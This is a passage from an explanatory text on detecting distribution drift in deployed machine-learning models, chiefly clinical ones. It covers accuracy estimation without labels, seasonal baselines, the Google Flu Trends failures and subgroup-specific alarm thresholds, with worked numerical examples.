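Some methods try to estimate accuracy without new labels. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. This works if the model is calibrated on the new data, which means that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong. For the network that Hein and colleagues tested on photographs of house numbers, it would have been 80%, although every answer was wrong.

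Another approach is to damage the data deliberately and measure the effect on accuracy. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) applied 25 combinations of blur and haze to 4,110 pictures of speed-limit signs. A sign-reading network was at least 70% accurate on 15 of the resulting sets, between 40% and 70% accurate on seven, and below 40% on three. They trained a second network to assign each picture to one of these accuracy bands, so that a car could drive normally, slow down or hand over control. The second network chose the right band for 92% of test pictures.

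The second network did better than always answering "normal", which would have been right 60% of the time, so it had learned something useful. But its test pictures had the same artificial blur and haze as its training pictures, and different versions of one photograph could appear in both sets. The method assumes that real damage looks like the simulated damage, which would not be true of a sticker on a sign or a new sign design.

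The *Suitability Filter* of Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) tests directly for a harmful fall in accuracy. It uses twelve numbers from a classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two scores. A logistic regression, trained on labelled data from the original source, turns these numbers into a probability that the classifier is right. The filter averages this probability over a test set and over the new, unlabelled data. It returns "suitable" if a statistical test rules out that the new average is lower by more than a margin m, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

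An ordinary drift test needs evidence to raise an alarm, whereas the filter needs evidence to give approval. With few cases, the drift test therefore usually raises no alarm, which staff may take as good news, while the filter does not give approval.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter with a margin of zero, so new data counted as unsuitable if accuracy fell at all. The table shows how often the filter was correct and how often it labeled unsuitable data as suitable.

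| Task | New data | Correct verdicts | Unsuitable data approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | Same source | 82% | 2.7% |
| Land use in satellite images | Different source | 92% | 1.8% |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Same source | 100% | 0% |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Different source | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Abusive online comments | Same source | 93% | 0.2% |

On the satellite images, accuracy fell by more than three percentage points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter approved none of these. Most of its errors involved smaller differences in accuracy. The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments implies, because they reuse three trained models and 46 portions of new data in different combinations.

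The filter's guarantee depends on the probabilities being about as accurate on the new data as on the old, or on someone knowing how inaccurate they are. Pouget and colleagues state that they can't limit the rate of wrong approvals otherwise. They designed the filter for changes in the inputs and do not claim that it handles changes in how common each outcome is. Because the filter measures average accuracy, it could also approve a model that had become dangerous for a few patients.

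No method that works without labels can avoid an assumption of this kind, because pure concept drift doesn't show in the inputs or the model's outputs. If two hospitals send a model identical inputs, but the model is right 95% of the time at one and 75% at the other, the method must give both the same accuracy estimate, which will be wrong by at least ten percentage points for one of them.

People often assume that the mix of cases has changed but the error rate within each group has not. This lets them weight the old error rates by the new shares, which gives the 92.75% in the sports clinic example. In the formula, this assumption makes the right-hand sum zero. The assumption fails when the oximeter is faulty, and the new patient mix would not reveal the problem.

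### Should a monitor watch inputs or outcomes?

Researchers disagree about whether to monitor a system's inputs or its performance. Subasri and colleagues argue that waiting for performance to fall is impractical in a hospital, because outcomes such as deaths are known too late. Inputs are available immediately, so an alarm based on them can prompt a check before many patients are harmed.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that harmless changes should not trigger a warning, since they don't justify retraining a model or calling in an expert. Their method therefore tracks the model's errors. It needs correct answers for only some cases, and those answers can arrive late and in batches.

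Kore and colleagues favour monitoring inputs, but they accept that it isn't needed for safety when correct answers arrive promptly and contain no errors. They doubt that hospitals often have such answers. If software extracts the answers from doctors' notes, a change in the patients can alter the notes and make the extraction less accurate, which could hide a real fall in the AI system's performance. Whether to monitor inputs therefore depends mostly on how long the answers take and how far staff can trust them. A lender that waits a year to learn which borrowers default has more reason to monitor its inputs than a department where a doctor can review a case the same afternoon.

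Kore and colleagues suggest using input alarms to decide when to pay for labels. This saves money, but the alarms can't detect changes that don't appear in the inputs. If staff checked cases only after an alarm, they could go months without checking any while the faulty oximeter was in use. Regularly checking a few cases, whether or not an alarm has sounded, would help catch changes that the alarm misses.

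### What a small random sample adds

If the emergency department has a doctor review randomly chosen cases, the share of errors among them is an unbiased estimate of the current error rate, whatever kind of drift has occurred. With a true error rate of 8%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for 100 cases and 2.7 points for 400. At five cases a day, collecting those samples takes 20 and 80 days, respectively.

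The cases checked must be a random sample of current patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its mix of patients. If its model is right about 90% of men and 80% of women, its accuracy in the sample is 89%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the model's true accuracy falls to 81%, but its accuracy in the sample stays at 89%.

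Unlabelled cases can make a small sample more precise. In the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a second model guesses the correct answers, and the labelled sample corrects its bias. In the simplest version,

estimated error rate = guessed rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − guessed rate) on labelled cases

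Suppose the department sees 6,000 patients in a month and a doctor reviews 200 of them. The second model's guesses put the first model's error rate at 6% in the other 5,800 cases and 5% in the 200. The doctor finds 18 errors in the 200, a rate of 9%. The estimated overall error rate is then 6 + (9 − 5) = 10%. If all ten of the cases flagged by the second model in the 200 are errors the doctor also found, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the doctor's reviews alone. Adding the guesses therefore reduces the standard error about as much as 200 extra reviews would. Poor guesses don't bias the estimate, but they can make it noisier, so the full method includes a weight that reduces their influence.

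The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if the guesses are poor. Zhang and colleagues report that the method was faster and more accurate than existing ones in tests on images, language models and telecommunications.

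This caution can delay an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach, which Zhang and colleagues extend, can use a standard inequality for the upper bound on the original rate. With 1,000 reference cases and a 2.5% chance of error, this puts the bound 4.3 percentage points above the measured rate, before any tolerance is added. Both methods also average over the whole time since deployment. If a model works well for 100 weeks and its error rate then rises by ten percentage points, the average takes another 25 weeks to rise by two points. Restarting the average regularly would shorten this delay, but every restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

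A small sample is also weak evidence about rare errors. If the model makes a life-threatening mistake in 1 case in 1,000, a sample of 200 will contain no such mistakes 82% of the time. If the rate triples, it will still contain none 55% of the time. The department could review more of the cases where such mistakes are likely, such as patients with low scores who later return. It would then have to adjust the results for each case's chance of selection, or the estimate would no longer describe all its patients.

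## How should thresholds allow for the seasons?

Emergency departments treat more coughs and fevers in January than in August. This drift is often large, but it recurs every year, and a model fitted to several full years of data has already been trained on it. If engineers pool the reference data over the whole year, their monitor raises a false alarm every winter and fails to flag winter-like data in summer.

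Suppose a small emergency department sees 500 patients a week. Respiratory cases make up 30% of them in winter, 10% in summer and 20% over the year. If the reference data cover the whole year, the monitor compares every week with 20%, and the standard error of a weekly share is √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or 1.8 percentage points. If they cover only August, the monitor compares an August week with 10%, and the standard error is 1.3 points.

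| Week | Respiratory cases | Distance from the yearly average | Distance from the same season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal January week | 30% | 5.6 standard errors above | 0 |
| Normal August week | 10% | 5.6 standard errors below | 0 |
| August week with an outbreak | 22% | 1.1 standard errors above | 8.9 standard errors above |

With a limit of three standard errors, the pooled monitor sounds an alarm in a normal January week but not during the August outbreak, when respiratory cases have more than doubled. If it also tests for decreases, it sounds an alarm in every normal August week but not during the outbreak.

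Raising the threshold makes this worse. To avoid false alarms in January, the department would need a threshold of about 36%, and respiratory cases could then more than triple in August without reaching it. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) describe lowering sensitivity as a common response to changing conditions, but object that it also hides harmful changes.

### Comparing each week with the same week in earlier years

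A season-matched baseline takes its reference data from the same part of earlier years. The department could build one as follows:

1. For each week of the year, collect that week and the two weeks on either side of it from every earlier year.
2. Calculate the average share of respiratory cases and how much it varied from year to year.
3. Set the threshold by simulation, as for any other drift statistic, but draw whole weeks from this seasonal sample.
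4. Compare the live week with its own threshold, and move on to the next week's sample seven days later.

The main drawback of comparing a week with the same week in past years is that few past years are available. Suppose respiratory cases made up 26%, 30% and 34% of patients in the same January week of three earlier years. A standard 95% prediction range for the fourth year runs from 10% to 50%, so only a very large change would trigger an alarm. With ten years that varied as much, the range would be about 20% to 40%. Including neighbouring weeks helps less than their number suggests, because a bad flu year affects all of them.

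One unusual year can also distort a baseline drawn from only a few years of data. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, studied a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The hospital averaged 128 emergency visits a day from April to June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and 182 in the same months of 2021. The 2021 figure would look like a 42% rise against a baseline from 2020 alone.

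Some holidays change date from year to year. Easter can fall anywhere between 22 March and 25 April, so matching by calendar week can compare a holiday with ordinary working weeks. Engineers can match by the number of days before or after the holiday instead, but that leaves even fewer comparable days.

A long-term trend can also look like a seasonal pattern. Suppose the share of patients over 70 rises steadily from 25% to 30% during the department's first year of records. One year of data cannot show whether this is lasting growth or a yearly pattern. If engineers treat it as seasonal, they set the baseline for the following December at 30%, and only the second year's growth counts as drift. Replacing the baseline every year also hides slow growth, so the department needs to keep a full set of seasonal baselines as a frozen reference too.

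### Charting the errors of a seasonal forecast

Instead of keeping 52 separate baselines, engineers can fit one curve to the whole year. Epidemiologists have long used a method called Serfling regression, which in a common form is

expected share in week t = a + b·t + c·cos(2πt/52) + d·sin(2πt/52)

Here, a is the overall level, b is the trend, and c and d set the size and timing of the seasonal wave. The monitor charts the residual, which is the observed share minus the expected share. In the example, the curve swings between 10% and 30%, so a normal January week and a normal August week both have residuals near zero.

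The curve has only four numbers to estimate, so it needs less history than separate baselines. The residuals can also go into a cumulative sum chart. If respiratory cases in summer rose from 10% to 12%, each week's share would be only 1.5 standard errors too high and would rarely trigger an alarm by itself. A cumulative sum chart with a limit of 5 would detect the rise in just under six weeks on average.

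A smooth seasonal curve works badly when the season's timing varies from year to year. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, used Serfling regression to date American flu seasons, counting each season as started at the first of several consecutive weeks above the curve's upper 95% limit. Between 2003 and 2013, excluding the 2009 pandemic, the earliest season began in week 44, around the start of November, and the latest in week 8, in late February. A monitor that allowed for an average winter would raise false alarms in both early and late seasons.

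Refitting the trend term b to recent data also hides slow drift, just as refreshing the reference data does.

### Allowing for conditions other than the date

Cobb and Van Looveren's method adjusts for what they call a case's context, which is any condition that staff record with it. The context can be the date, the weather or, for the emergency department, the share of local flu tests that are positive. In their illustration, cameras photograph wildlife around the clock. A batch of night pictures that shows only wolves and owls is no cause for alarm, but a daytime batch should contain no owls.

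Whereas an ordinary drift test compares the reference and live data outright, a context-aware test checks whether the data s have the same distribution given the context c:

P_ref(s | c) = P_live(s | c), for every context c that occurs in the live data

The test works in five steps:

1. Record the context of every reference case and every live case.
2. Set aside the contexts of some live cases, for example a quarter of them.
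3. For each context set aside, compare whole reference and live records by MMD, giving significant weight only to cases with similar contexts. The test statistic is the average of these results.
4. Fit a classifier that estimates e(c), the probability that a case with context c comes from the live sample.
5. Relabel all cases at random, making each one "live" with probability e(c), and recalculate the statistic. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of relabelled results that exceed the real one.

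When the real live batch comes from January, relabelling by e(c) in the last step ensures that the artificial live batches also consist mostly of January patients. The usual permutation test would spread January's patients evenly over both samples, so the real batch would look extreme merely because it came from January.

Cobb and Van Looveren compared their context-aware test with a generalised season-matched baseline, which selects reference data whose contexts resemble the live ones and then applies ordinary MMD. In simulations where the live data covered a narrower range of contexts than the reference data, ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms, while both adjusted methods stayed close to the intended rate. The context-aware test detected real changes more often than the subset method at every sample size. Its advantage was largest when the live contexts formed two separate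 groups, such as summer and winter cases in one batch, because the subset method also compares records across the groups, which adds noise.

In a harder test on photographs, the context was the classifier's confidence in six broad categories. The context-aware test kept false alarms at the intended rate, but the subset method no longer did. The context-aware test also detected a change in one or two categories better than ordinary MMD, and did about as well when three or more had changed. The researchers created these shifts artificially, so the results don't show how well the context-aware test handles real seasonal changes.

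The method needs past cases with comparable contexts. If a heatwave is hotter than any in the reference data, there is nothing to compare its patients with. The choice of context also matters, because the test is designed not to flag any change that the context can explain. If engineers included the number of missing readings in the context, a failing sensor might never cause an alarm.

### How Google Flu Trends mistook winter for flu

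Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It started in November 2008 and was meant to be faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which arrive one to two weeks late. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that matched best.

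Those past figures included only seasonal flu outbreaks. When a new flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in spring 2009, Google's model missed the first wave. Olson and colleagues calculate that the model's estimates of the extra illness were 30 to 40 times too low. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency visits in one week, while the model's highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

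Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC investigated the cause in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011). Searches about flu complications (such as bronchitis and pneumonia) and their symptoms made up 48% of the model's search volume, while searches about symptoms of flu itself made up only 8%. People searched less for the complications during the pandemic, and they may also use different words for an illness in summer. In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one whose training data included the first months of the pandemic, and the new model followed the autumn wave closely.

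It then failed in the other direction in the winter of 2012–13, when its estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with 6.1% in the CDC's data. Its estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too early and peaked three weeks too late.

Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, argue that these large errors were mostly avoidable. With 50 million searches and only 1,152 data points to match, many searches were bound to fit by coincidence. The engineers had removed terms about high-school basketball by hand, because the basketball season coincides with flu. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". They mainly suspect that changes to Google's search service caused the later errors. Google began suggesting further searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses for symptoms in 2012, and both changes could increase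 flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Alarming news reports may have contributed, but they cannot explain why the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011.

A residual chart would probably have revealed this within months, since the CDC's figures were available for comparison almost every week. The errors also varied with the time of year, and one week's error helped to predict the next. A forecast based on the season and two-week-old CDC figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information.

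Correlation, a popular measure of such models, hid the problem. It shows whether two curves rise and fall together, and almost any curve that peaks in winter will rise and fall with flu. Over all the pandemic months of 2009, the original model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures, and Cook and colleagues concluded that it had performed well. In the first wave alone, the correlation was 0.29.

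*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls the model's bad reputation "probably misplaced", because the best-known criticism followed a season with unusually large errors. That defense is fair to the idea of using searches to estimate flu, but the model's run of overestimates began more than a year before that season. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### A winter virus in the summer of 2021

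Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can cause serious lung infections in infants, normally peaks in winter in temperate countries. Measures against COVID-19 suppressed it in the winter of 2020–21. According to the review *Respiratory syncytial virus*, fewer than 2% of tests in England were positive that winter, compared with the usual peak of 40% to 50%, and a broad peak followed in summer. *Hospital surveillance of respiratory viruses during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* reports that 325 of 1,457 hospital samples (22.3%) in Israel were positive in week 31 of 2021, at the start of August. *The assessment of future RSV immunizations* describes how such peaks overwhelmed children's services.

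A monitor that compares each week with a yearly average can miss a summer surge of this kind, because the weekly count may look ordinary. A season-matched monitor could have raised two alarms, one for the missing cases in winter and one for the extra cases in summer. Both would have been useful, because the patients had changed as well. *Resurgence of Respiratory Syncytial Virus in the Summer of 2021 in Denmark* (Lomholt, Emborg and colleagues, 2024) reports an epidemic that affected older children. A model trained mainly on infants with RSV in winter might perform badly on such patients.

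The surge also distorts later baselines. If respiratory cases made up 10%, 10% and 22% of patients in three successive Augusts, the average would be 14%, so another outbreak in the fourth year would stand out less. The median would still be 10%. Staff can use the median or mark 2021 as an exceptional year, but they should keep the 2021 data for testing the monitor.

Zheng, Warren and colleagues (2022), in *Relative timing of respiratory syncytial virus epidemics in summer 2021*, used Google searches to date the epidemic's start in each American state and found that the geographical pattern was still similar to that of a normal winter. They suggest using the start in Florida as a reference point for other states. A monitor could therefore count weeks from the start in Florida instead of from 1 January.

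### Seasonal drift in recent studies

Williams and colleagues give the most detailed account of a model's performance over several winters. They used data from 409,307 visits to the children's hospital in Perth to simulate five years of a model that uses the information available on arrival to predict how many patients will need a bed. The hospital averaged 214 visits a day in August, during the southern winter, and 161 in January. They compared nine retraining schedules with never updating the model, and measured the average gap between predicted and actual daily admissions.

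With weekly retraining, the gap averaged 2.6 beds over the five years. The quarterly figures give an average of 3.2 beds for July to September and 2.1 for April to June. Much of this difference comes from the winter of July to September 2021, when the gap was 5.0 beds and the number of daily visits was also at its most variable. In the other four winters, the gap was between 2.5 and 3.1 beds.

The long-term trend mattered far more than the season. Without updates, the gap grew from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024 because the model increasingly underestimated admissions. Monthly retraining kept the five-year average at 2.7, not significantly worse than weekly retraining, while yearly retraining gave an average of 4.1. A monitor that adjusted for the seasons but let its baseline follow the trend could have missed the growing gap.

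A fixed baseline can leave an alarm on almost permanently, as data from another hospital in Perth show. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, compared each quarter from 2018 to 2023 with all of 2016 and 2017. The population stability index for patients' main complaints exceeded 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. Comparing a single quarter with two whole years mixes season with trend, so the index alone cannot show how much of the change was new rather than seasonal. Matching each quarter with the same quarters of 2016 and 2017 would have separated the two better.

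A map that places similar months close together can also help to separate seasonal changes from trends. A season brings the points for the months back towards where they were a year earlier, while a trend moves them further away. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, mapped the written notes on 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain. Their software turns each note into an embedding, then positions the months by comparing the distributions for every pair. Warm and cold months lay at opposite ends of one axis, although the software used only the wording of the notes. The map also showed a gradual drift through the whole period, and the months before a change of protocol and storage system at the end of 2014 lay apart from the rest.

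Updating a model on the latest data can make it less accurate when conditions keep changing. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled pictures from 546 fixed wildlife cameras, where vegetation, weather and animals change through the year. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days or longer, trained a model on everything up to one period, and tested it on the next. For 20 of the cameras, the original model's average accuracy was 75.8%, and simple retraining reduced it to 53.2%.

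Seasonal change was only part of the reason. Some species appeared in very few training pictures, and a training method designed for small, unbalanced samples raised the accuracy to 82.2%. A model trained on pictures from all periods, including later ones, was still more accurate. In a hospital, too, the most recent month may be a poor guide to the next if the season is about to change.

### Planning for a season instead of raising an alarm

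If a model's decisions get worse in the same season every year, staff need a planned change rather than another alarm about something they already know. Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model for the season, using seasonal thresholds, or combining models fitted to different seasons. Giving the model the month as an input may not be enough. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, the accuracy of a model that predicts pneumonia in surgical patients still varied with the seasons, even though the researchers had included the month of surgery among the candidate predictors.

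Sometimes it is enough to change the operating point, the score at which the model flags a patient. Suppose 10% of the department's 500 weekly patients are urgent in summer and 20% in winter, and the model flags 80% of urgent patients in both seasons. It then misses 10 urgent patients a week in summer and 20 in winter. If lowering the operating point in winter raises the share of urgent patients flagged to 90%, the number missed falls back to 10. If it also raises the share of other patients flagged from 10% to 15%, doctors have to see 20 more non-urgent patients a week. The department can test this trade-off on records from earlier winters before making the change.

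The switch between seasonal settings should depend on a measurement of the season, such as a count of positive virus tests, rather than on the date. In 2021, a department that switched by date would have kept its summer settings throughout the RSV surge. With a test count, it could have changed them when the virus arrived. An alarm would still be appropriate if the season came at an unusual time or exceeded anything in earlier years.

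Engineers should adjust the expected inputs for the season but keep the same limit on the error rate all year. If a model is wrong about 8% of patients in summer and 14% every winter, a season-matched chart of its errors would never raise an alarm, because 14% is normal for winter. A fixed limit of 10% would raise one in the first winter.

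## How should thresholds catch a change in the people served?

Seasonal drift reverses within a year, but the people a model serves can change permanently. Rotalinti and colleagues list changes in age, sex, diet, behaviour, ethnicity and genetics, which can come with time or with a move to a new area. In their hypothetical example, developers train a model to detect early Alzheimer's disease from the speech of native English speakers in one region. When doctors use it nationwide, it wrongly flags people with other accents as cognitively impaired. Demographic change within one area usually takes years, but a merger can bring in new patients almost immediately, as when an urban hospital acquires rural primary care practices, an example from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

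If a model's overall performance falls after the mix of patients changes, staff can't tell from the overall figure whether the cause is the new mix or new errors within one group.

### The same fall from two causes

Suppose that a hospital's model flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients that it flags, is 90% for patients under 65 and 70% for older ones. If older patients make up 20% of sepsis cases, the overall sensitivity is

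0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% = 86%

Then several nursing homes open nearby, and the older share of sepsis cases rises to 45%:

0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 70% = 81%

The model works as well as before in both groups. But the total would also be 81% if the mix had stayed the same and sensitivity among older patients had dropped from 70% to 45%. In that case engineers should look for a cause, such as a new laboratory test or a faulty sensor. With the nursing homes there is no fault to find, but the model still misses 190 of every 1,000 sepsis patients instead of 140, so the hospital needs a model that works better for older people.

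Staff can separate the two causes by recalculating the total with the old shares, a method called direct standardisation. They multiply each group's current sensitivity by its share in the reference data (here 80% and 20%) and add the results. The standardised total stays at 86% if only the mix has changed and falls to 81% if the model has become worse for older patients.

The gap between the groups also gives a threshold for the mix. Each percentage-point rise in the older share lowers the total by 0.2 points, so a hospital that tolerates a fall of three points can set the limit at a 15-point rise in that share. The usual limits for the population stability index, which let the oldest age band in the emergency department grow by 40% without an alarm, aren't tied to harm in this way. The hospital knows its patients' ages on admission, so it can watch the mix without waiting for diagnoses.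 But the older share of sepsis cases also depends on how often older patients get sepsis, which takes longer to measure.

An ordinary alarm on the total doesn't make this distinction. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), researchers tracked a mammogram model's sensitivity with a CUSUM chart over 200 batches of 1,000 samples. After batch 100, they added more samples from patients aged 80 or over and from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, two groups on which the model performed worse. The chart detected a sharp drop in sensitivity. Although only the patient mix had changed, the researchers call the drop a permanent degradation that makes adjustments to the model necessary.

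In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) compare the AI's scores at four American centres with a reference distribution. They warn that a different population can produce a large deviation even if nothing is wrong with the AI. They suggest that a centre check any anomaly against its own records, to see whether its patients are now older or their ethnic mix has changed.

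### A stable total with a failing group

Now suppose that the older share of sepsis cases falls from 20% to 10%, while sensitivity among older patients falls from 70% to 50%:

0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 50% = 86%

The model now misses half of all older patients with sepsis, but the total has not moved, so no threshold on it could catch this. The standardised total does fall, to 82%, but it can also miss a decline in one subgroup. If the mix stays the same and sensitivity rises to 95% for younger patients while falling to 50% for older ones, both totals remain at 86%. Only a separate threshold for each subgroup can reliably catch such changes.

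Something similar happened with an algorithm the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. A researcher told HMP Global Learning Network that a measure of care quality seemed stable while the algorithm wrongly flagged more and more patients. The measure therefore covered a different population than before, and policymakers could have concluded that care was steady or improving.

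A separate threshold for each group can compare the group's performance with its own past or with a fixed minimum. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends both, as one-sided tests. The two tests can have opposite results. A steady sensitivity of 70% for older patients would pass the comparison with the past indefinitely but fail a minimum of 80% from the first day.

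The mix of patients within a subgroup can also change. Suppose sensitivity is 80% for patients aged 65 to 79 and 60% for those aged 80 or over, and each band has half of the older cases. If the share aged 80 or over rises to three quarters, sensitivity among all older patients falls from 70% to 65%, and the model seems to have become worse for them. Narrower age groups would show that the mix had changed instead, but they contain fewer cases.

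### What subgroup alarms cost

To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a one-sided test that has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing the fall, a monitor needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

true cases. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If 4% of patients have sepsis, 69 cases occur among 1,725 patients, whom a hospital with 200 new patients a day sees in nine days. In a group that makes up 5% of patients, only one patient in 500 is a true case from that group, so the hospital has to see about 34,500 patients. That takes almost six months.

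| Task | True cases needed | Patients needed for the whole hospital | Patients needed for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,725 | 34,500 |
| Detect a fall from 90% to 85% | 252 | 6,300 | 126,000 |
| Detect a fall from 90% to 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% | 139 | 3,475 | 69,500 |

The last row matters when a hospital tests many groups, because false alarms add up as they do across many input features. With 20 groups, a false alarm rate of 0.25% per group keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but doubles the wait to almost a year.

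Staff should therefore choose a few groups in advance. If they look through 20 groups with 50 true cases each and pick the worst, its measured sensitivity will typically be about 82%, even if the true sensitivity is 90% in every group. Sensible choices are groups where the model did poorly in validation, groups that are growing locally, and groups where a missed case is especially dangerous. Finlayson and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to flag groups where a model is less accurate.

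A minimum group size, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* also sets in advance, prevents alarms based on only a few cases, but it leaves the smallest groups unmonitored. Researchers often leave out small groups too. For example, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* covers only White and Black patients, the two most common racial groups at the two hospitals it studied.

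### Pooling over time and between groups

The monitor has more evidence about a small group if it combines several months of cases. In the example, the 5% group has about 12 sepsis cases a month. A test on one month's cases would need at least four misses to raise an alarm, and it would detect a fall in sensitivity to 80% only 21% of the time. A test on six months of cases would detect it about 80% of the time. However, if sensitivity fell in the fifth month, two thirds of the combined cases would date from before the fall and make it harder to detect.

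Running a separate CUSUM for each group reduces this problem, because the sum can't go below zero and so a long good period doesn't offset later misses. *KAISEN* (2026) applies this method to a measure of how far a clinical model's errors differ between groups, and reports the average run length without a change and the detection delay. The paper reports little earlier work of this kind and describes its own as an initial probe, well short of a validated tool for monitoring patients.

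The monitor can also borrow evidence from other groups through a hierarchical model, which assumes that the groups' true rates vary around a common mean. In a simple version,

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × common mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and s² is the sampling variance of this group's rate. Suppose the common mean is 90%, the true rates have a standard deviation of five points, and the model catches 8 of 12 cases in a small group. The group's own rate is 67%, but w is 0.25, so the estimate is 84%. If the model caught 80 of 120 cases, w would be 0.77 and the estimate would be 72%.

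This shrinkage usually makes estimates more accurate on average. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes that separate estimates can exaggerate differences between small or noisy groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations of clinical trials in which shrinkage substantially reduced the mean squared error across subgroups. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) calculates that, in an example with ten small subgroups, a full hierarchical model gave each group's estimate as much information as 54 to 78 patients would, far more than the groups had. Cautious versions that allow a group to differ from the rest gained less.

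Shrinkage, however, does the most damage when a group differs from the rest, which is what a monitor is meant to detect. If the small group's true sensitivity is 67%, the estimate of 84% would not trigger an alarm set at 80%. In simulations of educational tests, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that heavy borrowing increased the error for very small groups that differed from the source of the borrowed data. None of these studies of shrinkage tested alarms on a deployed model. A reasonable compromise is to use pooled estimates to compare groups in reports, and to keep a separate, unpooled chart for each group where a failure would be serious.

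### Changes between and within seven Toronto hospitals

The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues tested several changes in the people served, using records from general medical wards between 2010 and August 2020. For each change, the researchers trained the death-prediction model on one set of patients (the source) and checked whether their detector could distinguish a second set (the target) from the first.

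| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Age | Shift for groups under 65, larger for younger patients |
| Sex | No significant shift |
| Arrival from a nursing home or an acute care hospital | Shift |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Shift |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No shift |
| More sensitive troponin blood test at two hospitals | No shift |
| Different number of BNP or D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Shift |
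| COVID-19 | No shift over the whole period, but shifts in April 2020 |

The detector found the April COVID-19 shifts only when it compared 14 days at a time, because the longer period diluted them.

The effects differed widely between groups. When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. After the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Performance also varied before any shift, with an AUROC of 0.86 for circulatory diseases and 0.77 for tumours, so a rise in the share of cancer patients could lower the overall figure by itself. Adding diagnosis codes to the inputs improved overall performance but widened the gaps between diagnostic groups, which a hospital that checked only the overall AUROC would have missed.

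Subasri and colleagues found that training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both community and academic hospitals. But the more community data they used to fine-tune the model, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. In simulations of updates over time, retraining after a drift alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays for each test, a p-value threshold of 0.01, and the previous 60 days of data for retraining.

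The study reports that these updates raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that never changed. A gain that large is hard to believe because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the study gives values of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups. The updates plausibly helped, but the reported size of the gain may be a mistake.

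### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, because nurses reported too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the false alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the pandemic. They also write that the shift fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The demographic change is a change of mix, whereas the altered relationship is concept drift.

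*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, counting at most one per patient per day.

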